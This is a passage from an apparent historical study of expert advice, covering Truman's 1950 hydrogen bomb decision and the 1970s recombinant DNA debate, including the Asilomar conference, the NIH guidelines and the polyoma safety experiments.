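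The scientists' changes of position make it even harder to treat their advice as a purely technical judgment. Galison and Bernstein reject the usual account of two fixed camps, which they attribute partly to historians' reliance on the transcript of Oppenheimer's 1954 security hearing. Oppenheimer and Fermi supported work on the Super during the war. In September 1945, after Hiroshima, they joined Lawrence and Arthur Compton on a panel that opposed it. Compton wrote that they would prefer defeat in war to a victory won with such a weapon. By early 1947, with talks on international control failing, Fermi wanted the work to resume, and Oppenheimer and Conant went along despite some doubts. Compton changed his mind too. After the Soviet test, Oppenheimer and Conant turned against the bomb again, while Lawrence campaigned for it. Teller was the most consistent of the main participants.

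These reversals followed political events more closely than new calculations. That does not make them dishonest, since a person can reasonably change sides on whether to build a weapon when the prospects for arms control change. But it means that these scientists' authority as physicists, like that of the scientists who wanted the bomb, covered only part of what they were recommending.

### The case for the bomb

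McMahon gave Truman the most detailed reply to the committee, in a letter published as *The Chairman of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (McMahon) to President*. He accused the opponents of contradicting themselves by calling the Super different in kind from an atomic bomb while claiming that atomic bombs would be adequate for retaliating against it. He asked why they objected to the Super in particular if it would achieve no more than existing weapons.

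McMahon calculated that destroying the 150 square miles that one Super could destroy would take about 23 atomic bombs, and that destroying 1,000 square miles would take 143. The committee's position was not really contradictory, however, because a weapon can be far more destructive than any available target requires. McMahon himself put Moscow at only about 120 square miles and Leningrad at about 110, so by his figures fewer than 40 atomic bombs would have covered both. He answered that a Super could miss by ten miles and still destroy its target, that it would free atomic bombs for other targets, and that it could destroy fleets, armies and scattered air bases.

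McMahon saw no moral dividing line between one large explosion and many smaller ones that did the same damage. He pointed to the fire raids on Hamburg and Tokyo, which by his figures had each killed more people than the Hiroshima bomb. He also thought it strange to accept a Soviet promise without inspection, when the United States had insisted since 1946 that atomic weapons required strict international control.

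Strauss wrote separately to Truman on November 25, arguing in *Letter to President Harry S Truman* (Strauss, 1949) that the United States should not renounce any weapon that an enemy "can reasonably be expected to possess". Under this burden of proof, the United States had to build a Super even if nobody knew whether the Soviets were close to one, whereas the committee's majority thought the same uncertainty left room for restraint. Strauss added that a "government of atheists" was unlikely to hold back for moral reasons. He also quoted a 1945 report in which some of the committee's present members had called fusion one of the most important subjects to study.

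The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) told the secretary of defense on November 23 that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union alone to have the weapon. They wanted to find out whether it was feasible, expected that American restraint would not stop anyone else, and said these considerations "decisively outweigh" the moral objections. The chiefs had no more authority to weigh morality than the physicists did. A month earlier, Bradley and his colleagues had appeared less certain of the weapon's value and could not say clearly which targets required it.

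The Commission itself divided three to two. In its memorandum to Truman, published as *The Chairman of the United States Atomic Energy Commission (Lilienthal) to President* (Lilienthal, 1949), it handled the disagreement better than the committee had in its report. The commissioners first listed 11 technical premises that all five accepted, then gave their separate recommendations. They agreed, for example, that the bomb had a better than even chance of working, that the Soviets could probably build one in about the same time as the Americans, and that Supers might not greatly increase the area the United States could destroy by 1956.

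Lilienthal, Sumner Pike and Henry Smyth advised against the bomb. Strauss and Gordon Dean wanted to approach Moscow secretly about arms control and, if that failed, to develop the weapon. All five had accepted the same technical premises, so Truman could see that the physics did not explain their disagreement. Smyth, the only physicist among them, admitted that he had no special competence on the wider questions and doubted that even the wisest people could predict events. He preferred to hold off partly because a decision not to build would be easier to reverse.

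The evidence on one factual dispute changed while Truman was considering the matter. The committee's majority had been alarmed about the global effects of radioactivity from "a few" Supers. On November 9 the Commission warned that about ten might pollute the atmosphere dangerously, but said that it expected a better answer soon. Sixteen days later Strauss reported that new studies put the number at "many hundreds". Experts could settle this kind of question by further work, but no similar study could have shown whether the Soviets would respond to restraint.

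### The special committee

In November, Truman asked three officials to advise him: Secretary of State Dean Acheson, Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson and Lilienthal. Lilienthal and Johnson clashed so badly that the three met only twice. Acheson did much of the work through his staff and in private conversations. His aide Gordon Arneson recalled in the *R. Gordon Arneson Oral History Interview* (Johnson, 1989) that Acheson talked at length with Conant, Oppenheimer and Lilienthal but was not persuaded. According to Arneson, the four State Department officials working on the question all thought there was no real choice. Truman received the dissenters' reasons in writing, because the Commission had attached the advisory committee's report to its memorandum.

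Lilienthal described the last meeting, on January 31, 1950, in a memorandum. Acheson brought a draft that would have ordered work to determine whether the bomb was feasible, deferred a decision about producing it, and started a review of national policy. The three men struck out the clause deferring the production decision. Lilienthal then objected that nobody had examined the military assumptions behind the program, particularly the country's reliance on atomic weapons. He wanted the review to come before the decision. Acheson replied that the pressure for a decision was too great for that. Lilienthal signed the recommendation anyway, and the three went straight to the White House.

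Historians usually say the meeting with Truman lasted seven minutes. In the best-known version, Truman asked whether the Russians could build the bomb, the three men said they could, and he answered that in that case there was no choice. This version comes from a 1969 article by Arneson. He had been on the special committee's staff, not one of its three members, and he was writing 19 years later, so the exact words are doubtful.

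Lilienthal took part in the meeting and wrote his account soon afterward, which makes it the better source. He recalled that he had barely begun to explain his reservations when Truman cut in. Truman said he could have had a quiet review if Senator Edwin Johnson of Colorado had not talked about the superbomb in public, but the excitement since then had left him no alternative. The Spectator (1950) reported that Truman would probably not have made his announcement in that form, or so soon, if not for Johnson. History Today's *The Development of the Hydrogen Bomb* quotes Truman, without giving a source, as complaining of "being blitzed" by the military, and judges that he had little doubt about what he would decide.

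In Arneson's version, Truman responded to an estimate of Soviet ability that the Commission, Strauss and the Joint Chiefs had all given him, while in Lilienthal's he responded to public pressure. Neither man described any discussion of the claim the committee's majority most needed Truman to accept, that atomic bombs would be enough for retaliation.

### Deciding without choosing

Truman's order was narrower than the public argument suggested. In a letter, he directed the Commission to find out whether a thermonuclear weapon was technically feasible, and left the Commission and the Defense Department to set the scale and pace of the work together (Truman, *Page 4 from Truman. Papers of Harry S Truman. President's Secretary's Files*, 1950). He told the public only that the Commission would "continue its work on all forms of atomic weapons", including the hydrogen bomb (Truman Library, *Statement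 by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*, 1950).

The political scientist Warner Schilling argued in 1961 that Truman had decided without actually choosing, by taking the step that closed off the fewest alternatives. The bomb's advocates got a program, and its opponents got a policy review and no explicit order to produce the weapon. Officials who disagreed deeply about strategy could all sign the document because nothing in it settled whose strategy was right.

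This compromise was weak because nobody could separate finding out about the Super from making one. The advisory committee had warned that only a full test could show whether a design worked. The special committee asked in its report, as quoted in the National Security Council's *NSC 68*, whether a program to determine feasibility would prejudge "the more fundamental decisions". Truman received *NSC 68*, the policy review he had ordered, after the program had begun.

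Other parts of the order also went beyond an experiment. In *Intensification of the Thermonuclear Weapons Program*, a later Defense Department memorandum, William Foster recalled that Truman had directed officials to work on the bomb's ordnance and the means of carrying it at the same time. Schilling seems right that Truman avoided a choice on January 31, but Truman made it less than six weeks later, on March 10, 1950, when he approved preparations for production. By then, the physicist Klaus Fuchs had confessed to passing atomic secrets to the Soviets.

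### Which claims held up

Everyone who advised Truman on the odds thought the bomb would probably work. They disagreed more about how long it would take. The advisory committee estimated five years, the Commission thought at least three, Strauss suggested about two, and McMahon hoped for early 1952. American scientists exploded the first full-scale device, code-named Mike, on November 1, 1952, three years and two days after the committee's report. Mike used liquid deuterium. The Bravo test in March 1954, still within the committee's five years, demonstrated a design that engineers could readily adapt for aircraft.

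The committee and the Commission therefore gave the best forecasts of when the bomb would work, although one success is not enough to show that "better than even" was the right probability. McMahon was wrong to treat the five-year figure as an attempt to make the work seem less urgent.

Teller was right that someone could build a hydrogen bomb, but wrong about how. A 1946 conference that he helped lead concluded that his design was on the whole workable and that simple changes would fix any faults. Serber, who attended, was convinced by 1949 that the Super as then conceived would never work. Seven months after Truman's order, Los Alamos' *Status of the Thermonuclear Program* (1950) still said it was impossible to tell whether any thermonuclear weapon was feasible. The laboratory did not know how much tritium it would take to ignite pure deuterium, or whether the flame would then spread. Calculations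 in 1950 by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam and others suggested that Teller's design would need far too much tritium and that the flame would probably go out.

Teller and Ulam solved the problem in early 1951 with a new arrangement that let a small fission explosion ignite a fusion explosion of any size. When Truman made his decision, no American had a design that would have worked. This supports the committee's choice to estimate the odds of success for the whole effort but not for any particular design.

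Forecasts about the Soviets were worse on both sides. McMahon warned that Stalin might have a Super within three years, or even in less than two, and Strauss thought a Soviet program might be close to completion. In August 1953 the Soviets tested a bomb that got part of its energy from fusion. York says it was not a true superbomb, because it used a large amount of fission material to burn a fairly small amount of fusion fuel. He says it was probably less powerful than a 500-kiloton fission bomb the Americans had tested the year before. The Soviets tested their first superbomb, with a yield of a few megatons, in November 1955.

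That was six years after the committee had doubted that the Soviets were certain to succeed within ten years. The members had not ruled out an earlier date, but their wording encouraged too much confidence in a later one. McMahon had noticed that some of them had correctly expected an early Soviet atomic bomb. By Goldman's track-record test, an official should have trusted those members on this question, but they guided him poorly.

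Some of the evidence for a Soviet lead was also bad. Lawrence, Alvarez and McMahon all pointed to Pyotr Kapitza, a leading Soviet expert on low temperatures, as a sign that the Soviets were working on the Super. But Kapitza had left the Soviet bomb project at the end of 1945 after quarreling with its overseer, Lavrenty Beria.

Fermi and Rabi were right that the United States could detect a Soviet test. McMahon had heard that deuterium and tritium would leave no trace that distant instruments could detect, but York writes that Americans could tell immediately that the 1953 Soviet bomb was partly thermonuclear. Further study did not support the early fear that about ten Supers might dangerously pollute the whole atmosphere with radioactivity, but the Bravo fallout showed that a single bomb could harm people well beyond the test site.

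The largest claims remain untested because no country has used a hydrogen bomb in war. Nobody knows whether atomic bombs alone would have deterred an attack, or whether a country without hydrogen bombs would have lost.

### York's alternative histories

After the government declassified most of the committee's report in 1974, York asked what would have happened if Truman had followed its advice. York had directed the weapons laboratory at Livermore, which Teller had campaigned to create. He assumed that the United States would have improved its fission bombs and continued developing the booster, while the Soviets would have ignored its restraint and tested their partly thermonuclear bomb in August 1953, as they actually did. He thought that test would have started a large American program with better computers and more experimental data than Teller's group had in 1950.

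York then compared two possible outcomes with the real one:

| History | First American superbomb | First Soviet superbomb |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | November 1952 | November 1955 |
| Worst plausible alternative | September 1955 to April 1956 | November 1955 |
| Most probable alternative | September 1955 to April 1956 | 1957 or 1958 |

He thought the later Soviet date more likely because the Soviets had learned from Mike that a much better design existed, and its fallout might have given them clues to that design. Even in the worst case, he argued, a few months' difference between first tests would not have mattered, since a country typically needs several years to go from a prototype to a significant number of weapons. In the meantime the United States would have had a large stock of fission bombs, including 500-kiloton ones. He called the common belief that the committee's advice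 would have led to disaster "almost surely wrong."

York also described a better outcome, in which the superbomb came late enough that Dwight Eisenhower and Nikita Khrushchev could have agreed to limit it. He thought the odds of this were much less than even, but that the benefit would have justified a small risk.

Soviet evidence counts heavily against that hope. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, wrote in his memoirs that he joined a group working on it in 1948, well before Truman's decision. He believed that Stalin and Beria already understood what the weapon could do and that nothing would have made them give it up. He thought they would have seen American restraint as a trick or as weakness. Sakharov was a junior scientist in 1949 and was inferring his leaders' motives, but he knew the program from the inside and was a prominent advocate of disarmament by the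 time he wrote the memoirs.

His testimony weakens the two histories in the table less, because York had already assumed that the Soviets would go ahead, but it does bear on the reasons York gave for a Soviet delay. Sakharov remembered that he and a colleague had collected fresh snow, hoping to find traces of Mike, and that a chemist absent-mindedly poured the concentrated sample down the drain. Other Soviet weapon designers also denied learning anything useful from the fallout.

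York's other reason for a delay is harder to dismiss. The Soviet designers reached their own version of the Teller–Ulam idea in the spring of 1954, more than a year after the Mike test showed them that a far larger explosion was possible. They might have found it just as soon without that example, since the weakness of their earlier design gave them a reason to look for a better one, but their denials about the fallout do not show that they would have.

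Dean had raised a different objection in 1949, fearing that renouncing the bomb would give the Soviets a potential monopoly and might shake the confidence of America's friends in Western Europe. York's argument about stockpiles does not answer this, because a single Soviet test could have frightened allies. In York's worst plausible scenario, though, an American test would have followed the Soviet one by no more than about five months.

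## Conferences and laboratory tests: recombinant DNA, 1973–1982

Sometimes the experts developing a technology are the ones who warn of its risks. They can then meet to agree on safety rules and, if they can recreate the conditions for the event they fear in a laboratory, test whether it happens. Biologists did both in the 1970s, after learning to move genes between species. They voluntarily stopped some experiments in 1974, agreed on rules at a conference in 1975, and later gave laboratory animals bacteria that carried the DNA of a tumor virus.

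Bacteria keep some of their genes on small loops of DNA called plasmids. A biologist can cut a plasmid open with an enzyme, insert DNA from any other species, and put the loop back into a bacterium, as Talbot explains in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* (1983). The bacterium then copies this *recombinant DNA* each time it divides. The foreign piece is usually no more than one gene, in a cell that already has thousands. If the bacterium can read the gene, it may also make the protein the gene encodes, which is how biologists got bacteria to produce human insulin.

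In 1971 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg was planning to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumors in hamsters, into the bacterium *Escherichia coli*. He postponed the experiment after Robert Pollack, who was teaching a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, heard about the plan and telephoned him. *E. coli* lives in the human gut, and Pollack feared that the experiment might cause cancer in people, as Pollack and Cobb recall in *Are there any good experiments that should not be done?* (2022).

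SV40 had contaminated early polio vaccine, and the data already available on several million recipients showed no change in cancer rates, according to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991). But nobody knew what the virus's DNA would do inside a gut bacterium.

The Office of Technology Assessment (1981), in *Impacts of Applied Genetics*, a report for the US Congress, divided this kind of accident into four steps:

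1. A dangerous gene gets into a bacterium.
2. The bacterium escapes from the laboratory.
3. It multiplies and establishes itself outside.
4. It produces something that causes disease.

The chance of the accident is found by multiplying the chances of each step, given that the earlier steps have happened. If each chance were 1 in 100, the chance of the accident would be 1 in 100 million. In the early 1970s nobody had good figures for any of the steps, but the list shows which step each later safeguard or experiment addressed.

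### The moratorium letter

In June 1973 biologists at a conference in New Hampshire learned that a new enzyme made it easy to join DNA from different sources. They voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards, and narrowly voted to publish their request. The Academy turned to Berg, who met six colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in April 1974. One of them, Norton Zinder, said that if they "had any guts at all" they would tell people not to do the experiments.

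That July, Berg's group published a letter asking scientists worldwide to voluntarily defer two types of experiment. One type would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from tumor viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids or to other viral DNA. The group also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, to form an advisory committee, and called for an international conference.

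The signers had no evidence that anyone had been harmed or would be. They shifted the burden of proof onto researchers, including themselves, but only for two kinds of work. Biologists' reactions varied widely. Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama pledged to stop his experiments of the first type and sent colleagues a 16-page memorandum arguing for tighter restrictions. Ephraim Anderson, a British expert on gut infections, wished the Americans had written "less pompously".

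### Asilomar

The conference met from February 24 to 27, 1975, at Asilomar, on the California coast. Berg made the final choice of guests and, by Fredrickson's count, invited about 90 Americans and 60 people from 12 other countries, nearly all of them molecular biologists. Sixteen journalists also came and agreed to publish nothing until the conference ended. Philippe Kourilsky, a French participant, later regretted that no ecologists had attended.

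The guest list affected the quality of the advice. On the second day a panel proposed detailed restrictions on work with plasmids. Anderson asked its members to raise their hands if they had handled organisms that cause epidemics, and they admitted that they had too little experience with them. They were experts on genes, but three of the four steps in the feared accident depended on how bacteria spread and cause disease.

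The participants agreed that containment should match the estimated risk. They acknowledged in their statement that the estimates would be difficult and intuitive at first, and would improve with knowledge. Physical containment, such as sealed cabinets and filtered air, made escape less likely. Biological containment, which the British-based biologist Sydney Brenner promoted at the meeting, would use bacteria and plasmids too weak to survive outside the laboratory, so that an escape would matter less.

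This rule let people who disagreed about the danger agree on what to do. Someone who thought a gene might cause cancer and someone who doubted it could both accept using a bacterium that would die in the gut. Cleaner reactors had calmed the argument over safe doses of radiation in a similar way. But someone still had to rank experiments by risk, and the participants argued about the rankings until the last hour.

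One dissenter, the NIH virologist Andrew Lewis, changed the outcome during the meeting. He studied natural hybrids of SV40 and a virus that causes respiratory infections. The panel on animal viruses wanted most experiments to go ahead under existing rules for moderately risky tumor viruses. Lewis refused to sign the panel's report and argued in a minority report that researchers should also wait for carriers that were safe at least in theory. A day later, all the panel's members signed a new report endorsing both physical and biological containment for putting viral DNA into bacteria.

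Other dissenters thought the proposed rules were too strict. James Watson, a co-discoverer of DNA's structure, had signed the moratorium letter but now wanted to end the moratorium without adopting the plasmid panel's categories of restriction. Maxine Singer, an organizer, asked him what had changed in six months. Joshua Lederberg, who had won a Nobel Prize for his work on bacterial genetics, feared that the recommendations would become law.

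The organizers wrote the final statement overnight. *Science, Society, and the Expert Town Meeting* (Dworkin, 1978) is an eyewitness account of what followed. Participants received about 2,500 words at 8:30 on the last morning and had to finish by noon. People proposed amendments too quickly for others to write them down, and Lederberg complained that the organizers were "railroading" the group. Stanley Cohen, a Stanford scientist who had helped develop the technique, protested that he could not support a text without seeing its wording. Only four or five people voted against the statement, including Lederberg, Watson and Cohen.

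Fear of lawsuits also influenced the statement. Dworkin, a law professor, had told the scientists the night before that they might be liable if their work injured anyone. He advised them to err on the side of strictness if they wanted to avoid outside control. Several drafters told him that the legal discussion had a major effect on the statement. An official reading it could not tell how much of its caution came from the biologists' estimates of the risk and how much from their fear of courts and regulators.

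### What the conference left out

The organizers told participants to concentrate on scientific questions and leave ethics aside. They also kept biological weapons off the program, although the ban on stockpiling such weapons did not cover research on new ones, as the Office of Technology Assessment later noted. The only nonscientists with a formal role were four lawyers, one of them Singer's husband.

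The organizers knew about the ethical questions. Berg had corresponded with the bioethicist Leon Kass, and participants at an earlier Asilomar conference, in January 1973, had discussed the social and ethical implications of using viruses to alter genes, according to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025). Another recent history, *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, describes how about 80 people at a summer school in Sicily in 1971 discussed the hazards and prospects of genetic engineering until midnight. So the organizers deliberately narrowed the subject in 1975. That made agreement possible in three and a half days, but it meant nobody at the conference discussed whether the research should happen at all.

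Participants at the 1973 meeting had already disagreed over values, and better data on bacteria would not have settled that disagreement. Francis Black of Yale said that five or ten deaths might be a small loss compared with the number of lives that cancer research could save. Watson answered that the dead might have no connection with the work, and certainly none with the fame it would bring.

The strongest critics stayed away from the 1975 conference. A group of left-wing scientists called Science for the People sent an open letter asking to extend the moratorium until the public had a say, but the participants never formally discussed the letter. The signers included Jonathan Beckwith, whose team had been the first to isolate a gene, so the group could not be dismissed as uninformed. Dworkin thought the conference appeared to reach a consensus only because these dissenters were absent.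 He also saw why they might prefer not to come, since attending and losing would have given the result more moral authority.

Three eminent scientists led the later criticism. Robert Sinsheimer, who chaired the biology division at the California Institute of Technology, had been one of the more cautious participants at Asilomar. Time's *Doomsday* reported that he called biologists "the custodians of great and terrible power". The biochemist Erwin Chargaff objected in *Science* in 1976 that nobody could take back a new form of life after releasing it, and that it was foolish to use a bacterium that lives in people. George Wald, a Nobel laureate at Harvard, supported efforts to ban the research there. Watson called the critics "kooks" and "incompetents".

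Science for the People's *Gene Implantation* argued that the technology's benefits would be just as valuable in 25 years as in 20, so going slowly would do little harm. That is not true for anyone whom an earlier treatment would have helped. But the critics had a better point about irreversible harm, because containment can fail and the damage might be permanent, while a moratorium can always be lifted later.

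### The guidelines

The NIH's new Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee held its first meeting the day after the Asilomar conference and adopted the conference's statement as temporary rules. At first, all the committee's members were scientists, and some did the kind of research they were regulating. In August 1975, 48 biologists signed a petition complaining that the committee's draft guidelines were much weaker than the Asilomar rules and asking for broader membership. The committee tightened the guidelines. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, committee members thought the result was too strict but felt they had to be overcautious because they knew too little about public health.

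As NIH director, Fredrickson had to decide, so his history of the conference is also an interested party's account. He held a public meeting in February 1976, sent some criticisms back to the committee, and issued the guidelines that June. The guidelines banned some experiments and assigned the rest to levels of containment. The four physical levels ran from P1, an ordinary hospital microbiology laboratory, to P4, where scientists worked through gloves built into airtight cabinets. The three biological levels, EK1 to EK3, required increasingly weak strains of *E. coli*.

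The guidelines bound only institutions that received NIH money. Other federal agencies adopted them, but private companies could ignore them. Members of Congress introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA in 1977, but none reached a vote of the full House or Senate. Some cities made their own rules. Cambridge, Massachusetts, did so after appointing a panel of residents to study the question.

The rules also made it harder to find out whether they were necessary. Fredrickson observes that the experiments the Asilomar participants most wanted to restrict were the ones that would eventually be needed to determine the risks. A permanent ban would have left the question open indefinitely. Because the guidelines allowed dangerous-looking experiments under high containment, researchers could still test whether the danger was real.

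### Could the laboratory strain cause an epidemic?

Most researchers used a strain of *E. coli* called K-12, which laboratories had grown since the 1920s. In June 1977 the NIH gathered about 45 experts at Falmouth, Massachusetts, to discuss whether it could become dangerous. This time, the guests were specialists in infectious disease and microbiology. They reached three main conclusions, which the Office of Technology Assessment summarized:

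- K-12 does not flourish in the human intestine.
- Researchers had not seen the type of plasmid that the guidelines permitted spread from K-12 to other *E. coli* in the gut.
- K-12 did not become harmful even when researchers used standard techniques to give it genes known to help bacteria cause disease.

The last finding was especially useful because the researchers had been trying to make the strain more dangerous. A bacterium needs many traits working together to cause an epidemic, and K-12 lacked too many of them for a single added gene to make it able to do so. The finding therefore did not depend on guessing which gene a careless biologist might insert.

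Curtiss also changed his mind. In 1974 he had wanted tighter restrictions than Berg's group did, but after experimenting with *E. coli* he wrote to Fredrickson that using K-12 with its approved plasmids posed no danger to people. An official has particular reason to listen to an expert who withdraws a public warning because of his own results. Goldman's layperson could notice such a reversal without understanding the microbiology.

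Some of this reassurance had been available at Asilomar. The plasmid panel's report included calculations of how unlikely K-12 was to become a dangerous gut bacterium, but Fredrickson writes that the debate moved too fast for people to think about them. Anderson and a British colleague had also presented evidence that K-12 was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria. In the two years between the meetings, researchers ran new experiments, and the right specialists had time to consider evidence that others had overlooked.

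### Testing the feared event

The Falmouth experts mainly considered whether altered bacteria could establish themselves and spread. Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin, two NIH virologists, led a test of what would happen if such bacteria got into an animal. They used polyoma, a virus that infects mice and causes tumors in hamsters. In 1974, Berg's group had asked everyone to defer certain experiments, including joining the DNA of a tumor virus to a bacterial plasmid.

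They chose polyoma as a worst case because it was the most infective tumor virus known for hamsters. If a bacterium carrying polyoma DNA could not start an infection or a tumor, bacteria carrying DNA from other tumor viruses would be less likely to. An infection or tumor would have shown that Pollack's fear was realistic, at least in rodents.

The team put the virus's DNA into K-12 and gave the bacteria to animals by mouth or by injection. They published the main results in two papers in *Science* in 1979. Mark Israel led the paper on experiments that used plasmids to carry the viral DNA, and Hardy Chan led the one on experiments that used a virus that infects bacteria. The team also had to know how infectious polyoma was without the bacteria. Otherwise, if the animals stayed healthy, they couldn't have ruled out that the dose was too small or the viral DNA was harmless.

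Israel, Chan and colleagues (1979) compared the infectivity of polyoma viral DNA with that of the whole virus in *Biological activity of polyoma viral DNA in mice and hamsters*. Injected DNA was 10,000 to 100,000 times less efficient than the virus at infecting mice, though its average infective dose was still only 0.0001 to 0.001 micrograms. Mice that ate microgram quantities of the same DNA did not become infected.

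Free DNA did not infect mice when fed to them, so to be dangerous, a living bacterium would have to carry the DNA into the gut intact and release it into the animal's cells. In the tests, polyoma DNA inside *E. coli* caused no tumors, and mice given bacteria with the viral DNA on a plasmid did not become infected. An important exception was that some combinations of plasmid and viral DNA did cause infections when the researchers used them without the bacteria. This showed that the joined DNA could still be infectious and that the test could detect it.

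The Office of Technology Assessment overstated the contrast when it wrote that just a few molecules of free viral DNA could cause tumors. Polyoma's DNA is about 5,300 base pairs long, so the smallest average infective dose that Israel and colleagues found in mice contained nearly 20 million molecules. The comparison still supported the case for safety, because the bacteria did not make viral DNA more dangerous than the virus it came from.

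Virologists at a workshop in Ascot, England, had reached the same conclusion by argument in January 1978. They thought a virus was probably less risky as recombinant DNA inside a bacterium than on its own. If so, it made little sense to require much stricter containment for a piece of a virus than for the whole virus, which laboratories already handled.

### How much the tests covered

In *Nature* in 1979, Barbara Rosenberg and Lee Simon objected that the experiments had tested only some of the hazards. Others raised similar doubts on the NIH committee and elsewhere. One doubt was that polyoma might be harmless inside bacteria for some reason that didn't apply to other tumor viruses. At one committee meeting someone proposed repeating the test with several more viruses, but nobody could say how many would be enough. Critics also suggested that bacteria might give viruses a new way to spread,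 even if each infection was unlikely.

The objection about polyoma is fairly weak. The team had picked the virus because it seemed likely to produce a positive result, so its negative result is stronger evidence than one from a virus picked at random. But the objection about scope is right. No experiment with a tumor virus could show what would happen if a gut bacterium produced a hormone, and a result for *E. coli* did not automatically apply to yeast or to other bacteria that industry wanted to use.

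Scientists dealt with the hormone question mainly by calculation. The discovery that animal and plant genes are structured differently from bacterial genes had made it unlikely that a bacterium would produce an animal protein by accident, but this did not apply to bacteria deliberately designed to produce one. Newspapers had suggested that escaped insulin-producing *E. coli* might colonize people and upset their hormones, so participants at a workshop in Pasadena, California, in April 1980 calculated how much insulin the bacteria could add.

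They used exaggerated assumptions, as the physicists had in their report on igniting the atmosphere. They supposed that the altered bacteria would replace all the normal *E. coli* in the gut and devote 30 percent of their protein production to the raw form of insulin, and that all of it would be absorbed into the blood. On these assumptions, the bacteria would add 0.6 units of insulin a day, while a person normally makes 25 to 30. Similar calculations for several other hormones gave changes of less than 10 percent.

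Interferon, a protein that doctors were trying as a cancer treatment, was an exception. Under similar assumptions, the bacteria could release about as much interferon as the maximum daily dose given to cancer patients, and nobody knew the long-term effects. The reassuring results for other proteins are more convincing because the same kind of calculation could also produce an unwelcome one.

The remaining doubts depended on the burden of proof. No number of tests would have satisfied people who wanted proof that recombinant DNA was harmless, while those who wanted evidence of harm before restricting research could reasonably say they had not yet seen any.

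### Wright's critique of the consensus

*Molecular Politics*, by the historian Susan Wright, describes how interest groups, including scientists and corporations, competed for control of the technology as American and British policy developed between 1972 and 1982. She argues that the agreement about its safety was partly manufactured, and that considerable scientific uncertainty remained while the aim of policy moved from preventing harm to freeing a promising industry from restrictions.

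The published summaries of Falmouth give her some support. The experts' three conclusions concerned one strain and the plasmids that the guidelines allowed. Talbot, an NIH official, described the result more broadly, as a consensus that K-12 was harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA could not turn it into a pathogen. In its history of the debate, the Office of Technology Assessment went further and reported that the experts had found the alleged hazards of the research "unsubstantiated". A member of Congress who read only that sentence would have thought the meeting had settled much more than it had.

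In 1977 biologists also used the favorable evidence to lobby Congress against bills they considered too restrictive, circulating reports as soon as they had them, some still in draft. The NIH proposed looser guidelines in September 1977 and issued them in December 1978, before the polyoma papers appeared in *Science* and before it published a formal program for assessing risks.

Critics thought the scientists' careers had influenced their judgment as well. Science for the People's *Dealing With Experts* pointed out that researchers stood to gain publications, appointments and esteem from moving quickly, while most working people would face a different balance of benefits and risks. But this criticism applies better to molecular biologists than to the specialists at Falmouth, many of whom worked in other fields. It also doesn't explain why Curtiss first demanded stricter rules and then changed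 his mind.

A stronger reply to Wright is that political pressure could affect how people described the results without producing the results. K-12 grew poorly in the human gut regardless of any lobbying. The researchers also published unwelcome findings, including that some kinds of free recombinant DNA caused infections. Wright seems right that scientists and officials presented a narrow agreement as a broad one, but the narrow agreement was well founded and covered the bacterium used in about 80 percent of the regulated experiments.

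### Relaxing the rules

The December 1978 revision lowered the required containment for most experiments and exempted those that seemed least hazardous. It also expanded the NIH committee to 25 voting members, at least six of whom had to know about subjects such as law, public attitudes, the environment or public health. Each local safety committee needed at least two members from outside the institution to represent the surrounding community.

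Under the revised rules, anyone could propose an amendment, which the NIH would publish for at least 30 days of comment before the committee discussed it in public and voted. Officials then amended the rules about every three months. From January 1980 researchers could do most experiments with K-12 at the lowest level of containment, and by August 1982 many more kinds of work were exempt from the rules. Some experiments, such as transferring genes for powerful toxins, still needed special approval.

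This procedure corrected one of Asilomar's main weaknesses. In 1975 the participants had to guess the risks in a few days, and a wrong guess could have become a permanent rule, as Lederberg feared. Because the NIH could amend its guidelines without a new law, those guesses mattered less once better evidence arrived. Congress's failure to pass a statute may have made the guidelines easier to revise, though it also left private companies free to ignore them.

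The guidelines were still inconsistent, because they did not cover cell fusion or DNA injection, which could also combine genes from different species. If mixing species was dangerous in itself, as some critics believed, the NIH should have regulated those methods too. The Office of Technology Assessment thought the NIH had most likely regulated only recombinant DNA because it was the most effective method at the time.

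### What fifty years of use show

By 1983 biologists had used recombinant DNA for over ten years, in thousands of laboratories, and had produced millions of clones (bacteria or other cells carrying copies of an inserted piece of DNA). Talbot reported that nobody had demonstrated any actual hazard. If three million clones had each been a fair test, and none had caused harm, we could be 95 percent confident that the chance of harm per clone was below about 1 in a million. This is much better evidence of safety than the fact that the world survived one nuclear test.

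The calculation has two weaknesses. Most of the clones were of ordinary genes in feeble bacteria, so they provide little evidence about the risks of the experiments that the guidelines prohibited. The calculation also assumes that someone would have noticed any harm, but records of laboratory accidents are poor. Researchers are unlikely to have missed the cancer epidemic that people feared in the 1970s, but they could have missed a few infected laboratory workers.

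It is harder to decide how much credit the rules deserve. Pollack and Cobb write that the debate led to clear measures that let people use the technology safely. Watson and Lederberg would have expected the same good record with fewer rules. The record of the early years fits both views, because either strict containment or harmless bacteria would explain the absence of accidents. But after officials moved most K-12 work to the lowest level of containment, the predicted epidemics still did not occur, which suggests that the strictest early precautions for K-12 had been unnecessary.

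Watson and Lederberg were therefore closer to the truth about ordinary K-12 experiments than Chargaff and Wald were, but they did not have the Falmouth evidence or the polyoma results when they voted in 1975. Fredrickson argues that nobody should judge the conference by the later absence of harm or the later benefits, because its participants could have known neither. Temporary, adjustable rules were a reasonable response by that standard, particularly since they allowed the experiments that showed the rules could be loosened.

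The safety record covers only the accidents that the organizers chose to discuss. It does not show whether they were right to leave out deliberate misuse. The risk of misuse depends on what people want to make, not on how well E. coli K-12 survives in the gut. Scientists put biological weapons on the program when they returned to Asilomar in February 2025 for the conference's fiftieth anniversary.

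## A panel of lay citizens: Cambridge, Massachusetts, 1976–1977

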